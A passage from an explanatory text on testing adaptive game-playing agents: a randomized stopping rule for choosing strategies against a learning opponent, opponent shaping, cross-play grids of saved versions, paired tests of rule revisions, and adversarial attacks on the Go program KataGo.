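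The timing of the player's pick must depend on private randomness. Tossing a coin at the end to decide whether to pick does not help, because the opponent still knows when the end comes. Even with random timing, the opponent can guess that the player will stop after one particular game and make its repair then, so the player can allow at most a 5% chance of stopping at any given point. To pick a good strategy 95% of the time, the player needs at least 19 possible stopping points.

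The paper's method, SPAR (Sequential Private Accumulated-excess Rule), spreads out the risk as follows:

1. The player draws a secret number between 0 and 1.
2. It keeps a score for the strategy that rises after a win and falls after a loss. To test a win rate of 65% against a target of 60%, a win multiplies the score by 1.083 and a loss by 0.875.
3. The score has a cap. When a win would push the score above the cap, the excess goes into a separate account.
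4. The player picks the strategy once the account reaches the secret number.

The cap is low enough that, once the strategy has fallen below the target, the account grows by no more than 0.05 on average. This limits the chance of a wrong pick to 5%. The guarantee assumes that a repaired weakness stays repaired while the player keeps using the strategy.

With q as the target win rate, Δ as the strategy's initial margin above it and ε as the permitted error, the number of practice games grows in proportion to

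q(1 − q) / (ε × Δ²)

For a target of 0.6, a margin of 0.2 and an error of 0.05, this comes to 120. If the player knew that the opponent never adapts, ln(1/ε) would replace 1/ε and the figure would be about 18. Both figures leave out constant factors. At this target, the proof covers only margins up to 0.05, and at 0.05 the formulas give 1,920 and about 288. The first figure is about 6.7 times the second at both margins, because the ratio depends only on the permitted error. At an error of 0.01, the ratio rises to about 22. The larger figure applies even if the opponent does not adapt, since the player cannot know that in advance.

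The constants matter a lot. For the 0.05 margin, the paper's bounds put the worst-case requirement between 120 and 102,400 games. Its simulations are more informative. In two of them, the only good strategy won 62% of games for most of the run, just above the 60% target. The formula gives 12,000 games for this 2-point margin. The method used about 13,400 games on average in one simulation and 15,000 in the other, including those spent screening four strategies, and picked correctly in 96.7% and 94.5% of runs, respectively.

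The opponent's weakness also has to last for about as many games as the player needs. With a margin of 0.05 and 1,920 games, the win rate could fall by no more than about 0.00003 per game. No procedure can guarantee success against an opponent that learns faster than this.

The paper's rock-paper-scissors study used matches that 21 people had played against a bot that learns quickly. The bot counts how often the player repeats the previous move, changes to the move that beats it, or changes to the move that loses to it. It predicts the most frequent of these choices and plays the move that beats its prediction.

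Suppose that after 100 rounds the counts are 40 repeats, 35 changes to the move that beats the player's previous one, and 25 changes to the move that loses to it. The bot expects a repeat, so a player who keeps changing to the losing move wins the next 15 rounds. The count for that change is then also 40, so the chance of winning the next round is one half. After that, the strategy loses every time.

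The researchers replayed each match from its state after round 100, with their procedure choosing the moves in place of the person. Its candidate strategies were those three choices. With a target of 55% wins and 80 rounds available, it picked a strategy that still met the target in 8.81% of replays. A standard likelihood-ratio test, which assumes a fixed win rate, did so in 4.76%, or one match in 21. With 200 rounds available, the procedure's success rate fell to 1.55%, because its first trial of each strategy took 32 rounds instead of 2, which gave the bot more time to learn. The other methods never picked a strategy.

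These results measure how a selection procedure performs against the bot, not how well people adapt to it. They also cover only a single fixed strategy. A player who kept the same counts as the bot could earn about half a point a round indefinitely by switching among the three choices as the bot's prediction changed.

### Shaping what the opponent learns

An agent can also choose its moves for their effect on the opponent's learning, which researchers call opponent shaping. An ordinary learner treats the opponent's strategy as fixed during each gradient step. An agent using Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), introduced in 2017, also calculates how its own change will alter the opponent's next step. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents can learn to cooperate in the manner of Tit-for-Tat, while ordinary learners end up defecting. LOLA needs a model of the opponent's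 learning rule and looks only a short way ahead. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), from 2022, removes both limits. It treats a whole stretch of the opponent's learning as one move in a larger game and trains the agent on the total payoff across many such moves. A shaping agent's score depends heavily on its opponent, so a tester should pair it with several kinds, including some it did not train with and one that never learns.

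### Playing every saved version against every other

When both players learn, the match score can stay level whether both improve or neither does. A tester can save both players at intervals, then switch learning off and play every saved version of one against every saved version of the other, as *CATArena* does with its agents' programs.

The table gives the expected payoffs per round for the learning bot described at the start of this section and an agent that always finds the best response before the bot shifts again.

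| Agent's saved version | Bot version 1 (mostly scissors) | Bot version 2 (mostly paper) | Bot version 3 (mostly rock) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, always rock | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Version 2, always scissors | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Version 3, always paper | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 |

Each agent version beats the bot version it was responding to and loses to the next one. The agent adapts every time, but all three versions average 0, so it is no stronger at the end than at the start. If both players were improving, each agent version might win half its games against the bot version saved at the same time, while version 3 won 80% against bot version 1 and version 1 won 20% against bot version 3. The match score would stay level even though both players had improved a great deal.

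The same grid shows how quickly each player adapts. For every saved bot version, the tester finds the next agent version that beats it and counts the rounds between the two saves, which gives the agent's response time. Reversing the roles gives the bot's. The interval between saves has to be shorter than the faster player's response time, or whole cycles of adaptation will happen between saves and go unrecorded.

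A saved version must include everything that affects play, which for an agent that adapts in context means the record of play as well as the weights. Matches between frozen players can be long, unlike tests of adaptation speed, and 1,000 rounds per pairing are enough for a precise result. Ten saved versions of each player make 100 pairings, or 100,000 rounds, which takes little compute for small programs but a lot for language models.

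The grid covers only one pairing of agent and opponent, and a different opponent would have led the agent to different strategies. Repeating the experiment with several opponents, then pairing saved versions from different runs, can show whether the agent learned replies that work only against its own opponent.

An agent can lose old skills unnoticed as it adapts to a changing opponent. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes two studies in which opposing robot programs revised themselves over eight generations. Some failures kept recurring, and the paper recommends testing each new program against past opponents.

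### Accepting a change only after paired tests

An agent can run a similar test on itself before it changes strategy. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, August 2026) introduces OASE (Opponent-Aware Selective Evolution), a method for language-model agents that store their strategies as written rules. When several agents revise their rules at once, an agent's payoff can fall even after a good revision because its opponents have improved too.

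OASE has a language model propose several revisions of an agent's rules. It then plays each revision and the current rules in matched simulations, with the same random events, the same memory for the agent and the same opponents, which it draws from recent saved versions. The estimated gain is the average difference in payoff:

gain = average of (payoff with the revision − payoff with the current rules)

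A revision qualifies only if its gain reaches a set threshold. OASE chooses among qualifying revisions based on their gains and how much they differ from the other agents' rules. If none qualifies, the agent keeps its current rules. All agents update at the same time, and OASE then adds the new versions to the archive.

Setting the threshold involves the same trade-off as tuning a change detector. A high threshold rejects revisions that only did well by luck, but it delays useful ones. With a low threshold, the risk of accepting a useless revision grows with the number of proposals. If each of five useless revisions has a 5% chance of passing, at least one passes 23% of the time.

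Zhang and colleagues tested OASE in a sealed-bid auction with four bidders, where the winner pays its own bid. The equilibrium strategy is to bid 75% of the item's value to the bidder, and the agents' initial rules included bidding 90%. Over 15 generations, OASE's agents stayed close to equilibrium, while agents that revised their rules without paired tests drifted away from it. A search for better strategies found an average gain of 0.010 with OASE and 0.049 without it. The difference was much smaller in a market where firms with private costs choose how much to produce. The final distance from equilibrium there was 0.065 with OASE and 0.077 without it.

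The auction is a weak test of adapting to opponents. If the bidders' values for the items are uniformly distributed, as the 75% figure implies, bidding 75% of an item's value is the best response whether the other three bid 90% or 80%, so an agent could learn this rule without learning anything about its rivals. OASE also accepted far fewer revisions, and Zhang and colleagues measure success mainly by distance from equilibrium, so their results are better evidence of stability than of fast adaptation.

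### Fixed programs against adaptive attackers

When only one side adapts, it can trust its practice results, which gives it an advantage. KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, does not learn during a match. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy of it. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), the attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, although amateur players easily beat the attackers.

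The attackers did not play Go well. The most effective attack lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it, a danger human players easily see. It worked even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and beat several top programs. In 2023, an amateur used a known weakness to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo (Choi, *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*; the headline reverses the result).

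KataGo's developer then added positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested whether this had worked by training the attackers further against the updated versions:

| KataGo version | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The extra training made KataGo harder to attack but did not remove the weakness. Testing only against the old attackers could have missed this, since the winning attackers were new. A defence should be tested against old attackers, to check that it has kept its gains, and against attackers that have had time to adapt to it.

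Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a series against KataGo in July 2026 under conditions that gave him a considerable advantage. He received a two-stone handicap. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), valued it at a lead of about 17 points, while Lantz, in *go lives*, called it a slight advantage, roughly equal to one extra move at the start. Shin had five hours for each game, and KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and did not calculate during Shin's turns.

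Shin lost the game on 17 July, then won by 4.5 points on 19 July and by 11.5 points on 21 July. According to the reports, he changed his plan after the loss and chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. The Korean newspaper 서울신문, in *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), credited his final win to securing territory and avoiding fights. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, published in September, overlooks the amateur's 14 wins in 2023.

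Unless the organisers altered KataGo between games, Shin was the only player who could adapt, and his change of plan suits an opponent that is dangerous in fights. But three games are too few to show that the change caused the wins. If the handicap gave Shin an even chance in every game, he would win both of the last two games a quarter of the time without adapting.

Shin's individual moves could provide more evidence than the three results. A strong program can estimate how many points each move gains or loses, so a tester could compare the average loss per move before and after the change of plan. This measure is biased, because a move that avoids a fight may lose a point by the program's estimate and still be the best choice for a human protecting a lead.
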